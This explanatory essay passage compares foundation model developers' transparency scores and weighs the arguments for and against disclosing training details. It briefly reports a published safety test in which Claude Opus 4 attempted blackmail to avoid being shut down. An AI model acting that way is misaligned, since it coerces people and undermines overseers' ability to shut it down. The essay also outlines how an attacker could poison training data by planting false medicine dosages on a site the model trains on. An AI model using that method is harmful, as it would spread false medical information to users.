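Before Gemini came out, researchers at Stanford and Princeton had begun scoring this kind of disclosure for foundation models, which are large models that serve as the basis for many products. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers for information on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the wages of the people who work on its data. Fourteen submitted reports, and each could earn one point per indicator.

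Google entered "Gemini 1.0 Ultra API" as its model. Companies submitted their answers in February 2024 and could contest their scores until April, so the index reflects the revised text and not the December one. Converted from percentages to points, the results for the four companies include the following:

| Area (points available) | Google, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Anthropic, Claude 3 | Meta, Llama 2 |
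|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (10) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| People who worked on the data (7) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Training methods (4) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Safeguards and their evaluation (5) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| All indicators (100) | 47 | 49 | 51 | 60 |

The average for all 14 developers was 58, so only Meta was above it, and Google came last of the four.

Stanford CRFM gave Google credit for naming its training stages, describing the purpose of each, and saying where it used human labor. Google got no credit on the indicators for those workers' employers, wages and instructions. GPT-4 had the same results on five of these six indicators. It missed the point for human labor because, according to CRFM, OpenAI mentioned such work without making clear which phases involved it. OpenAI did get a point for describing labor protections, such as the right to opt out of unpleasant tasks.

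None of the four got a point for wages. Google stated in the revised text that its contracts with vendors require at least a local living wage, but it gave no figure. Bommasani and colleagues noted that only one developer that used outside data workers, the image-model company Stability AI, disclosed what it paid them.

Google's total had risen from 40 to 47 since October 2023, when the researchers scored PaLM 2. The Gemini report was longer than the PaLM 2 documentation and disclosed more about data workers, which gained Google two points. It disclosed less about training data, and Google lost both of the points it had in that category.

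The index measures tuning only roughly. Two researchers scored every answer separately and at first disagreed on 206 of 1,400, or about 15 per company. They settled these cases by discussion, but a gap of two or four points between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still means very little. The researchers also describe their own scoring as generous. The total covers many subjects besides tuning. For example, OpenAI's score rose by one point in six months because the company explained that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text.

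The 2024 index had no indicator for how a developer builds its reward model, so Google lost no points when it dropped the multi-headed reward model from the revised text. The researchers suggested adding one later.

The index does bring out a problem that Google shared with OpenAI. Both companies published a before-and-after result but did not release the "before" model. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI a point for measuring the effect of its safeguards but none for letting others check the result, because outsiders had no access to the early version of GPT-4 without those safeguards. It also gave OpenAI a point for the calibration test but none for the test's reproducibility, because OpenAI gave no information about the data.

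### The case for withholding details

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such large models as its reasons for withholding details. The competitive reason is easy to understand, because a developer may spend months finding a data mixture or a set of reward weights that works, and a rival could quickly copy the result if it were published. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that protecting such advantages gives companies a reason to invest.

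Google has stressed security more in recent years. In its answers about Gemini 2.5, published in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company argued that detailed information on training data makes data poisoning and attacks on privacy easier. For example, an attacker who knows that a developer trains on a certain small website about medicines could plant false dosages there and wait for the next model to learn them. Without a list of sources, the attacker would have to guess which sites to target.

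Other reasons are less noble. A list of sources can invite copyright lawsuits. Large companies need lawyers, engineers and executives to agree before they publish anything. Some developers in the index seemed to have misunderstood what the researchers wanted.

Openness can also bring bad publicity, which a company can avoid by not running safety tests or not publishing the results. Anthropic's 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a safety test in which the model attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Fortune (2025) praised the company for its transparency but asked whether the backlash would discourage others from being as open.

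### The case for publishing more

The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't check the results. For example, Google changed the closed-book error rates in the factuality section of its revised text without explanation, and outsiders have no way to find out why.

The arguments for secrecy also don't apply equally to everything Google left out. The security argument is strong for lists of data sources, but it's hard to see how an attacker could use the number of hedging prompts, the agreement between annotators or the share of questions that Pro declined. The competitive argument is strongest for reward weights and data mixtures. A rival would learn very little from the rate of needless hedging, except perhaps that Gemini had a weakness, which customers also have a fair interest in knowing.

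Test prompts are harder to disclose because published questions can end up in training data, but a developer can publish some and withhold the rest. A year later, Google DeepMind released about half of the prompts in FACTS Grounding, its benchmark for faithfulness to a supplied text. Even a few examples help, such as the Claude 3 model card's question about how the supermarket Berkeley Bowl got its name, which gives readers some idea of what Anthropic meant by an obscure question. Google did not publish any example from its factuality tests that included both an answer and its rating.

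More disclosure was also possible. Bommasani and colleagues found that for 96 of the 100 indicators, at least one developer earned the point. Disclosure might still have harmed Google's business more than it harmed the others. The top scorer was StarCoder, a code model from an open research project, and its makers had no lead over OpenAI to protect. Meta was giving Llama 2 away and earned its money from advertising, so it had less to lose if others copied its methods. OpenAI's account of its hallucination data is a better precedent for Google, because OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4 at the time.

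More disclosure doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate, and companies can raise their index scores by disclosing only what is easy and convenient. In the 2024 index, 12 of 14 developers described their models' risks, but only 5 had rigorously evaluated unintentional harms, which include bias and toxic responses.

Developers can also disclose some information without publishing everything. The EU's AI Act provides for some disclosures to regulators and business customers that are not made public. For factuality, Google could have given an independent laboratory temporary access to both versions of Gemini Pro and let it publish the scores. This would have protected the recipe, the prompts and the model while answering most of the questions about the 3.4%.

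### Disclosure by the end of 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and computing power among the areas where companies were most secretive. Part of this drop comes from changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made points harder to earn. They also added companies, including xAI, which tied for the lowest score, 14. The change in the average therefore doesn't measure how much less the same companies disclosed.

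The ranking is more informative, because the researchers scored every company on the same new test. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025, according to the announcement republished by Writing Partners. Google and Anthropic had trailed Meta in May 2024 but ranked above it in 2025. Meta had once published its exact number of example responses, but it released Llama 4 without a technical report and so gave no comparable account.

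Google published its first account of Gemini on the day of the launch in December 2023. It also released a technical report and a model card for Gemini 2.5, but British lawmakers criticized the delay in releasing them, citing the company's public commitments.

The index covered Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). One indicator gives a point for disclosing how the developer acquired its data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards Anthropic the point, partly for stating that it used data-labeling services, paid contractors and the conversations of users who had agreed to this. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* also awards the point, for a list that includes public Instagram and Facebook posts. OpenAI didn't get it, according to Stanford CRFM's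 *OpenAI Transparency Report*, and neither did Google, which answered that it used "most of these industry methods".

Google's other answers resemble its disclosure for Gemini 1.0. It did not disclose any amounts of data. When asked for the instructions it gives to people who create data, it replied that its guidelines call for giving workers verified instructions, which confirms that the instructions exist. Stanford CRFM gave no credit for either answer. It also gave none for Google's description of working conditions, because the description covered the company's general practices and not the people who had worked on Gemini 2.5.

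Google disclosed more about synthetic data for Gemini 2.5 than for Gemini 1.0. For Gemini 1.0, it said a model wrote some of the example responses but didn't name the model. For Gemini 2.5, it named the Gemini 1.5 and 2.x families and said it used synthetic prompts to improve the reward model and for reinforcement learning. It also listed feedback from "critics" alongside human feedback, so human raters were no longer the only named source of the reward. It still described its safety data recipes as "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI", the same wording as in December 2023.

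Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, now counts wrong answers separately from declined ones, which provides one of the numbers missing from Google's 2023 account. But finding out why Gemini 4 Argon is so much more cautious than GPT-6 Astra would require Google's training records.
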